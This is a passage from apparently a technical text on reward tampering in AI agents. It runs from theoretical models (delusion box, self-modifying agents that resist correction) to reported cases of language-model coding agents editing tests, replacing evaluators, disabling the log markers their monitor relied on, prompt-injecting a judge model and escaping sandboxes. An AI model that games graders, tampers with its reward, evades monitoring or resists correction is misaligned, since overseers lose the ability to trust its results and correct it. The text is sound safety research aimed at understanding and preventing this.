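An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to reward. An agent can have such a goal only if it is able to bring the event about and the event would raise its reward. In a diagram, this requires a chain of arrows that leads from a decision, through the event, to a reward. When the reward function can change, two kinds of chain lead from the first action to the next reward:

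$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

On the left, the agent earns reward by changing the state of the world, for instance by moving a diamond, while on the right it does so by changing the reward function.

If the diagram has no such chain of arrows, the agent does not have the goal of changing its reward function. An agent may also lack this goal when the chain is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, if the function already gave every state the maximum reward, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

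If a variable affects an agent's reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that reads a thermometer before deciding how much to heat a room can benefit from a more accurate thermometer, but not from one that always shows the target temperature. This rule matters for agents that learn what their users want.

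### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The reward function starts out wrong, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Two tiles on the grid control the parameters, and stepping on one flips its parameter. A third tile represents the user, who corrects the function to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks when the agent visits. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

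The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the goal area has room for all three, and ignore the time it takes to push them there. If the agent leaves the reward function alone and collects the rocks, it earns 2 per step. If it visits the user and collects the diamond, it earns 1 per step. But if it steps once on the diamond tile, both parameters are +1, and it can collect everything for 3 per step. A standard agent maximises the reward it will observe, so it steps on the tile and collects everything. The intended reward for this is 1 − 2 = −1 per step, so the user would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

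### Judging the future by the current function

One way to remove the attraction of tampering is to change which function the agent uses when it plans. A standard agent at step $k$ adds up the rewards it expects to receive, using whatever function will be in force at the time. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent scores the whole future with the function in force now:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

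Here $m$ is the last step. The agent might score better if $\Theta_k$ were different, but $\Theta_k$ was set before the agent chose its action, so the agent can't change it.

This method needs more access to the reward function than REINFORCE does, because an agent that judges imagined futures must be able to run the function on states it has never visited.

The idea goes back at least to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a routine that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that making it now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The same test applies to its utility function, the formula that defines success, so the program can replace that function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. For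 example, a diamond-collecting robot of this kind could start rewarding itself for standing still only after proving that doing so would bring in more diamonds.

An agent that uses its current reward function still needs some expectation of how it will act later. If the function changes, its later actions will serve the new one. For example, the agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then drag them all out again. Economists and decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two agent designs by how they deal with it.

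A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account how changing its reward function would affect its later behaviour. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do in each possible state under each possible setting of the function. This adds a longer chain of arrows, from the first action to the next reward function, then to the next action, the next state and the reward that the current function assigns to that state. In the grid, the agent foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds. Its current function assigns −1 to the diamond and 2 to the two rocks, so it avoids the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks.

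A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It therefore assigns the same value to two futures that differ only in whether the user corrects it. In the grid, the user's tile is just below the agent's starting square, on the shortest route to the rocks. The agent walks through the tile, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

| Agent | Final parameters (diamond, rock) | Goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
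|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | +1, −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-ignoring agent does the intended task and earns the lowest observed reward. Its success is partly due to the layout, because the agent has no reason to either avoid or seek correction. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would presumably go on gathering rocks until the user came over.

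An agent that ignores a predictable change can also do badly by its own standards. A commenter on Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions* gives an example in which an agent chooses A or B twice. Under its current function, AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. Between the choices, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. A TI-ignoring agent chooses A, expecting to choose A again for 10. After the swap it prefers B, so it ends up with AB, which is worth −1 under its original function. A TI-considering agent foresees this and chooses B both times, for a value of 1.

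The general approach has some experimental support. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter used a different grid, in which the reward function correctly rewarded diamonds at the start. The agent could push a word to change what earned reward, and rocks were more plentiful than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to earn more by pushing the word and collecting rocks. An agent that used the current reward function earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

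The second agent was model-free. It learned to predict the numbers of rocks and diamonds in the goal area separately, and it tried to maximise whichever number the current reward description specified. It could still push the word by accident, and would then collect rocks. The experimenters also had to tell it how the word on the grid determined the reward. They expect that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert to this method, and that model-free ones might be harder.

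Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, because its target assumes the agent will take the best next action, whatever it actually does. SARSA, a related algorithm, learns from the next action the agent actually takes, and some versions of it may be TI-considering.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

Under three assumptions, a TI-considering agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the function at all, assuming only that the function is private and state-based.

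The reward function must be **private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if other people or programs can read the function. An agent might then install a more cooperative reward function to persuade a trading partner to cooperate. The change could be worthwhile even by the old function if the partner's help were valuable enough.

The reward function must be **uninformative**, meaning that it must not contain information about how the world works. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may have a reason to tamper just to see how the user reacts. For example, if the agent changes its reward function so that it would go down a staircase, and the user rushes to undo the change, the agent learns that the staircase is probably dangerous. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to tamper, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward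 functions.

The reward must be **state-based**, meaning that the reward at a given step depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function stored at that step. Suppose the designers of the rocks-and-diamonds grid added a bonus for every step at which the diamond parameter was +1, hoping to keep it there. If the parameter was −1, the agent could earn the bonus by stepping on the tile. Using the current function would no longer prevent this, because that function would reward the change.

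Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully satisfy these assumptions. For example, a company's reward model is hardly private if staff inspect it and use what they find to decide what to do with the agent. The assumptions are still useful as a checklist.

### When a self-modifying agent changes its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents the same reasoning in a more general form. It describes a hypothetical chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, the agent can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent submits the command depends on how it calculates the command's value.

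Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor is 0.99, so a utility of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Normal play averages 0.6 per step by the original function, for a total of 60. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 per step by the original function, for a total of 10.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It values the command at 100 and normal play at 60, so it submits the command. The 2016 paper proves that permanently setting utility to its maximum is always an optimal policy for such an agent.

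An ignorant agent judges the future by its current reward function but doesn't account for how changing that function would affect its behaviour. It expects to go on playing well either way, so it values both options at 60 and is indifferent between them. It won't seek out the command, but it might submit it by accident or damage its own circuits in some other way.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how it would behave after the change. It compares 10 with 60 and keeps its current function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the environment nor its utility functions depend on the modifications themselves. It also covers only situations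 that the agent reaches, so the agent could adopt a policy that would act badly in a situation that never arises.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a weaker result, which assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops this assumption, so it holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

Heinisch had tentatively favoured something close to the hedonistic design because it seemed to avoid the inconsistency of the ignorant one. Heinisch tested it on the Simpleton Gambit, a deal that gives an agent maximum utility forever if it agrees to become a program that always takes the same action. The agent accepts whenever the promised utility outweighs the loss, as measured by its current function. In later discussion, Heinisch agreed that such an agent would sometimes wirehead.

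The realistic agent is the forerunner of the TI-considering agent, and the ignorant agent closely resembles the TI-ignoring agent. The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent's indifference as a defect because the agent may carelessly damage itself. In the later work on reward tampering, much the same indifference is an advantage because it lets users correct the agent.

A realistic agent resists attempts to fix its original utility function, even if that function is wrong. If the designers intended the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove random exploration from its own code, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even if it would have shown that the agent's model of the world was wrong. The agent would then set its own exploration bound, and its designers would have little control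 over it.

The 2016 theorem concerns only changes to the agent itself. It doesn't rule out the agent changing the chess program to report wins that never happened.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can control their own reward. They imagine a device called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that replaces the incoming observation with any other. A reinforcement learning agent's observation includes its reward, so the agent can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

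Their argument that the agent will use the box is short. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent assumes that it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

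$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \quad \text{that is, once} \quad p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If the intended task earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If the task earns 0.9, the figure is 91 per cent. Success at the task can delay the switch but not prevent it, as long as the task earns less than the maximum reward and the agent explores enough to raise $p$ to the required level.

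Ring and Orseau point out that Schmidhuber's proof requirement would not prevent a Gödel machine from using the delusion box. The usual formula for the machine's utility adds up the rewards it receives as inputs, so false rewards count as much as genuine ones, and the machine can increase its utility without changing the formula.

Only one of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider avoids constant use of the box. An agent that seeks a particular goal in its observations can fake the observations, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can make them trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge about its environment avoids the box because it learns nothing new from false observations, but few people want a robot whose only aim is to learn.

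Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best policy for an agent that maximises reward is the same as for an agent that only tries to keep its code intact. The box guarantees the agent maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so the agent only has to preserve its code. The argument is informal, concerns an idealised agent, and depends on the agent still receiving accurate information about the outside world. Everitt and colleagues (2016) describe a milder possibility, in which an agent that has changed its utility function doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

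Hibbard addresses the delusion box by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his examples, the world contains a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Using the box to feed itself false observations would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5, so the agent leaves the box alone.

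The example works because the world isn't fully predictable. Hibbard notes that if it were, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose nothing by deceiving itself. The designers also have to describe what they want in terms that will match something in a model the agent hasn't yet learned. Hibbard offers two examples but no general proof. A commenter on Heinisch's post had a more basic doubt about the approach, that a machine has only its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

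If reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the agent may also tamper with the model that produces them. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, two models represent the same belief, 90 per cent confidence in one state and 10 per cent in another, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models and the reward function stays the same, the function encourages the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore want to preserve its old model, even when further training would improve it. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this reason to interfere.

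### Learning what the user wants

An agent that protects or ignores its current function still has a problem if the function is wrong. A different approach is to make the agent uncertain about what it should value and let it learn. Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent in 2011. It considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on its history of actions and observations, $h$. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent looks through every possible future history and picks the action with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities that would hold in that future:

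$$\text{value of } a = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Suppose the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks. Each object is then worth ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0 on average, so the agent expects to gain nothing by collecting without asking. If it asks the user first, it will collect either the diamond, for a reward of 1 per step, or the two rocks, for 2. That averages 1.5 per step, so the agent has good reason to ask.

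Now suppose the agent also treats a note on the wall as reliable evidence and can write the note itself. If it writes "rocks", it becomes certain that the user wants rocks and expects to earn 2 per step, so it prefers the note to an honest answer. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) gives this kind of steering its name, works out when it arises for some types of agents, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

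One remedy that follows from Armstrong's work is to require that actions not change, on average, the agent's beliefs about the right utility function. Asking the user passes this test because the agent's probability for rocks starts at ½ and is equally likely to end at 0 or 1, so the average is still ½. Writing the note fails because it always raises the probability from ½ to 1.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a test that a program could carry out. The agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Without further constraints, it would choose the same actions as a standard agent, because averaging over all the utility functions that fit a reward of $r$ gives $r$. The paper therefore allows only actions for which the agent's prediction of the reward it will receive matches its prediction of how good the resulting state will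 be, given its beliefs about the utility function.

A chess agent might think rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely for any position. If it tampers with its sensor, it can predict with certainty that the sensor will report 1, but its beliefs about the utility function still give a probability of only one half that the position deserves 1. Because these predictions disagree, the agent is not allowed to tamper. Designers don't need to list every way of tampering with a sensor, but they must give the agent beliefs that agree whenever nobody has interfered with the reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably, and their proof covers only an agent that takes a single action.

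Processes like these are called uninfluenceable when the agent's actions can't affect what it expects to learn. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to build them.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about that reward. The intended parameter isn't stored on a tile, so the agent can't flip it. In the diagram, every chain from the user's data to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes straight to the user's tile and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not change its beliefs in response to that source.

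A program that implements this design must include in each imagined future what the agent would learn along the way. An easy mistake is to score every imagined future using the current best guess of what the user wants. In the earlier example, that guess makes every object worth 0, so the agent would see no benefit in visiting the user.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) give a more general reason for an agent to want such information. They extend a standard theory of rational choice to agents that are unsure of their own values, and prove that under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has positive expected utility. Their theorem concerns refinement that the agent chooses, so it doesn't show that an agent should welcome every change somebody else wants to make.

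The main drawback of direct learning is that someone must specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience alone, because it never observes the intended reward. Designers might assume that users choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption may be reasonable for an undisturbed user, but it doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. If it is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

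The second method uses a counterfactual reward function. The designers choose a safe policy that has little influence on the user. The agent predicts what the reward function would have become if it had followed this policy, and uses that function to judge what it actually does. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so the agent gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or stepping on the parameter tiles, because neither changes what would have happened under the safe policy.

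With this approach, the designer doesn't have to specify exactly how feedback relates to the user's wishes, provided that the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function and that this process works the same way in the real and imagined cases. But the agent may ignore a correction that would not have occurred under the safe policy. Suppose the agent breaks a vase while fetching a diamond, and the user responds by adding a penalty for breaking things. Under the safe policy, the vase would have stayed intact and the user might never have thought of the penalty, so the agent can disregard it.

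Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent an incentive to seek information. This is usually helpful, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. Dewey's approach has a related weakness, because an agent whose goal refers to what people want can try to change what they want. *Embedded Agency* reports that wireheading vanishes for agents that evaluate outcomes with their own utility function, but warns that such an agent might still give people a drug to make its job easier.

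### Protection from tampering and from correction

A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from all changes, including attempts to fix it. This is valuable if the function is right. For example, the agent would have a reason to prevent a hardware fault from flipping the diamond parameter. But it would have the same reason to prevent a programmer from flipping a parameter that was wrong from the start. It judges both changes by its current function, which contains no information about which change the designers would approve.

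A TI-ignoring agent allows the programmer's correction but also does nothing about the fault. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protection from accidents or the ability to make corrections is more important. For a new system, the ability to make corrections seems more important, since designers often discover mistakes in a reward function only after watching how an agent responds to it. They can also protect the hardware by other means, such as backups and access controls, but it is harder to compensate for an agent that works against correction.

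Even then, a TI-ignoring agent is indifferent only to the change in its reward function. If the user had to remove a rock from the goal area to make the correction, an agent that currently valued rocks might try to stop the user, because losing the rock would lower its score. Designers would have to make sure the correction didn't also deprive the agent of something it currently values.

Agents that learn what the user wants have the advantage of planning for corrections before they arrive. Because they know their goal may change, they have a reason to avoid actions they can't undo. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this kind of learning with the TI-ignoring design, so that the agent would learn what the user wants but be indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returned the current reward function,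 and the agent would have no reason to resist. It would then behave like an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, and the user could correct its reward function directly.

None of these designs corrects a bad reward function. The agent that played CoastRunners would still have circled the lagoon if it had judged every plan by its current reward function.

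## Language models that can reach the code that grades them

Theorists deliberately let the agents in the rocks-and-diamonds grid change their reward function, but engineers who train coding agents can give them similar access by accident. The language model in the guessing game had no such access, because the program around it only searched its output for a number. A coding agent has a shell, which runs the commands it types, and a file system it can write to. Its reward usually comes from running tests on the files it leaves when it finishes, and it may be able to edit some of the files that determine the test results.

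### How a coding agent gets write access to its reward

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a typical arrangement. They trained a version of Qwen3.5, a model with downloadable weights, to fix problems in software repositories. In each rollout:

1. The system starts a fresh sandbox with a copy of the repository inside.
2. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over many turns.
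3. When the agent stops, a verifier runs tests on the repository as the agent left it, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
4. The trainer compares the rewards within a group of rollouts and updates the weights.

It helps to split what the agent leaves behind into two parts. Let $w$ be the work, meaning the code that is supposed to fix the problem, and let $g$ be everything else that affects the verdict, such as the test files, the program that runs them and its settings. The reward is then

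$$r = V(w, g)$$

The designers never change $V$ during training, so the reward function is fixed in that sense. But each setting of $g$ gives a different scoring rule, so an agent that can write to $g$ can choose the rule. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, $g$ is part of the implemented parameter $\Theta_t$.

Protecting the test files is only part of the solution, because graders usually have to run the agent's code to test it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that the agent therefore keeps acting through its code after the agent itself has finished. If that code runs alongside the tests, it can change the reported results without editing the tests.

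This could be any of the four routes, depending on what the reward function includes. If it includes the tests and the code that scores them, editing a test changes the function, and overwriting a correct test result changes the reward signal. Looking up the answers is reward gaming, because it doesn't change the reward process.

Du and colleagues measured how often their agents did some of these things before they added defences:

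| Behaviour | Incidence before defences | Route | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository's history, which can reveal the answer | 4.6–20.5% | Gaming | Hide the history while the agent works |
| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% | Gaming | A firewall that the agent cannot change |
| Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% | Changing the reward function | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to them |

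If tests decide the reward, an agent that edits them changes its reward function, whatever the reason for the edit. Such an edit isn't always an attempt to cheat, since programmers routinely update tests along with their code. The assumption that an agent cannot change its reward function was false for these agents until engineers prevented them from doing so.

### From milder gaming to editing the reward function

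In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned milder kinds of gaming would go on to tamper with its reward function. They trained the model on a series of tasks it could game, first by telling users what they wanted to hear about politics and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent, and in 7 of those it also changed a test that could have revealed the edit. A comparison model that hadn't been trained on the gameable tasks never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

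The model could not have changed its reward this way if the reward code had been read-only. The researchers deliberately left the code writable, so the result is about what a model does with write access, not how often models get it in real training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar, more recent experiment. Researchers trained a much more capable model on 80 of the company's real training environments. A model had hacked each environment during an earlier training run, or reviewers had found it hackable. After this training, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function in simulated scenarios. It also tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

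Another language model made up the result of every command in these simulations, so no real grader was at risk. A protected grader would have blocked the tampering, but the model would still have been willing to attack other systems. Both experiments suggest that gaming in one environment can make tampering more likely in another, so designers have reason to fix gameable environments even when their reward functions are secure.

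### Cases from evaluators and developers

Models also interfere with graders when nobody has set out to study tampering. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw models try to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, and that the models often succeeded. Houlamy and colleagues recount two of METR's examples. In one, a model replaced the evaluator with one that accepted every submission, which amounts to changing the reward function. In the other, a model found the correct answer inside the running program, where the scorer had already calculated it. This was gaming, because the scorer still worked as intended. Running the scorer in a separate process, with files and memory the model couldn't reach, would have prevented both.

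These were evaluations, so no learning algorithm used the scores. If the same graders had supplied rewards in training, the updates would have made the behaviour more likely.

For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Anthropic found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent, using the internet access to download data that let it shortcut the task. In about 0.2 per cent of episodes, it gained more access within its environment than it was supposed to have, sometimes recovering information that had been deliberately hidden from it.

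Downloading an answer is gaming, and moving the grader to another machine would not have prevented it. The relevant barrier was the network restriction, which the model got past.

The same system card describes two hacks from evaluations. In one, the grader timed a function, and the model moved the computation into another function that ran outside the timed call. In the other, a forecasting task, the model found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting program on it. Both are gaming, but they need different remedies. Keeping the test set where the model couldn't read it would have prevented the second hack. Running the grader in a separate process from the model's code would not have stopped the first, because the timer was accurate but the designers had timed too little of the program.

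Isolation also can't protect a grader from persuasive text in a submission, because the grader has to read the submission to evaluate it. During early internal use, a version of Mythos Preview submitted code to a language model acting as a judge. After several rejections, some caused by a fault in the surrounding software, it tried a prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that another model will read. Anthropic found fewer than ten such cases and thought the attempt very unlikely to fool most models. The judge's code and weights stayed intact, so this is closest to gaming.

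Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026 because of a milder form of this behaviour. Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

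### When the agent controls what the grader reads

A hidden, unmodified grader can still fail if the agent controls the records the grader reads. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system tests each new version on coding tasks instead of proving that the change is an improvement. The language model stays frozen, and only the program around it changes. An archive stores the working versions, and those with higher scores are more likely to become the starting point for new ones. This process is closer to evolution than to reinforcement learning, with the test score acting as the reward.

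In one run, the researchers wanted the agent to stop making up tool use. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. The scoring function counted any of those markers in the model's own text as imitated tool use.

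Each version attempted three tasks, for a maximum average score of 2. One version reached 1.67 without cheating. In the lineage that led to it, the agent had improved its detection of invented tool use and tried remedies such as deleting it from the output. Another version scored 2 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring function had nothing to detect.

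This was input tampering. The researchers had already hidden the scoring function from the agent, and isolating it further would have made no difference. They could have prevented this by recording each tool call with a separate program, outside the code the agent was allowed to rewrite. Hiding the function may still have helped, because Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of hacking more often when the agent could read the function.

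The models that Africa and Ting trained to grade themselves had even more direct control. The update used the log-probabilities of both the answer and the grade, so a high grade made both that grade and the answer before it more likely next time. How much the models inflated their grades depended on the task. The gap between grades and accuracy was about 0.20 when the models judged whether film reviews were positive, far smaller than for summaries. Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks make inflation relatively more attractive early in training, because honest work is less reliably rewarded.

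Locking down the code would not have helped here either. Basing the reward on an external measure removed the incentive, but Africa and Ting warn that this might not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades to influence something else, such as the decision whether to deploy it.

### Environments with planted hacks

Hack rates from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because someone has to read the transcripts and decide what counts as a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this problem by planting the hacks and having a program flag each use. They gave language models text-based games such as Wordle, along with a mock file system that contained opportunities to cheat. They tested 12 models on 21 games, running five three-game sequences per model for each game. The hack rate is the share of sequences in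 which the model used the hack at least once.

| Planted opportunity | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| A bug in the game's source code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file showing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

All four hacks are gaming, because the models can't edit the rule that rewards a win. Moving the files out of reach would prevent three of the hacks. The fourth exploits a bug in the game itself, and hiding the source code would only make that bug harder to find.

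Hacking rates varied greatly between models, and a model that rarely used one hack might often use another. GPT-5.4, for example, never read the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28 per cent of sequences. In further experiments with five of the models, most hacked more as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate, but not to zero.

In longer sequences of Wordle games, models often played several games before they first used the hidden solution. Once they had used it, they almost always did so again. Their weights didn't change between games, so they were adapting to what was already in the prompt.

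The automatic test reliably detects what a model did but is less reliable for judging whether it was hacking. It flags any reading of the hidden file, so it would count a model that opened every file out of thoroughness as a hacker. The results are good evidence that models with file access often find and use shortcuts, but weaker evidence about tampering, because none of the planted hacks involves the reward process.

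### What isolating the grader achieves

Engineers protect graders in several ways, each with a weakness. Making tests read-only stops an agent from editing them, but not from submitting code that interferes with them when they run. Hiding the tests keeps the agent from seeing the answers while it works, but its code may be able to read them during grading if they are in the same environment. Moving the grader into a separate container, a sealed-off set of files and processes, protects it from anything the agent left running. Even so, in an experiment that Houlamy and colleagues cite, the strongest attacker succeeded in 63 per cent of its attempts against a grader in its own clean container, because the verdict came from the place where the submitted code ran.

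Their own framework, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. In one task, for example, the agent must extend a small programming language so that it can take every second letter of a word. A fresh environment runs the submitted code on "abcdef" and returns the output. A trusted program elsewhere holds the expected answer, "ace", and compares the output with it. Even if the submitted code takes over the whole test environment, it gains nothing by reporting that it passed, because the trusted program checks only the output.

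Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two coding benchmarks to this design. They had AI agents write 429 attacks on the grading process. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none.

They then asked a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, to pass each task without solving it. SplitBench rejected 84 per cent of completed attempts when the attacker knew only the general design. It rejected 75 per cent when the attacker could also read the grading code, though not the hidden answers. None of the 64 successful attempts exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself:

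- 47 exploited weak tests in the original tasks. In one, the model had to count the tokens in a dataset, and the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file. The model submitted a file containing every number below ten million.
- 12 relied on answers that were already public.
- 3 took over the program that reports the outputs and supplied the expected results without building what the task asked for.
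- 2 succeeded because of mistakes in converting the tasks.

Isolation therefore worked well against changes to the reward function or signal. Most of what remained was gaming, which isolation can't prevent because the grader correctly applies a test that is too weak. The three takeovers are input tampering, which the trusted program can't detect because it receives only the outputs and no information about how the code produced them.

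The protection is also limited in practice, because most of the tasks converted from one benchmark still rely on the test environment to report whether older features work, and submitted code can forge that report. A forged report isn't enough to pass a task, since the trusted program checks the new feature separately.

Protecting the grading process from the agent also depends on small details. *sudo L7* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists safeguards such as adding the scoring rubric only after the agent has stopped and shutting down any processes it left running. The study takes the grade directly from the grader's output because the agent might be able to modify a file containing it.

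All of this assumes that the model cannot escape its sandbox. Houlamy and colleagues told their attacker not to try, partly because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. But in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents looking for material related to their tasks got around network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system to get out of a container and take full control of the host machine. A similar escape would defeat every barrier in SplitBench. Keeping the software patched makes this less likely, but an untested route may remain.

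Stricter isolation can also make the reward less accurate. Many graders now run without internet access, so that agents can't download fixes and results don't depend on outside servers. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that such a grader may contain only the software packages the reference solution needs. A correct solution that needs a different version of a package then fails to build and gets the same reward as a wrong one. Designers often check that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails, but these checks don't detect this fault.

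## How limited exploration keeps sources of reward from being learned

The agent learns from its own attempts, so an escape route from a sandbox affects training only if some rollout takes it. An agent could therefore train for months in an environment where it could easily overwrite its reward, and finish with no tendency to do so. Designers can partly calculate how far they can rely on this.

### The gradient for a rare action

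The simplest case is a bandit with a softmax policy. The agent has one weight $\theta_i$ for each action and takes action $i$ with probability $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i} / \sum_k e^{\theta_k}$. If action $i$ always pays $r_i$, the expected reward is $J = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$. Raising $\theta_i$ makes action $i$ more likely and takes probability from the others in proportion to what they have:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_k}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_k \left( \mathbf{1}[k=i] - \pi_i \right)$$

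Here $\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ is 1 when $k$ and $i$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward is then

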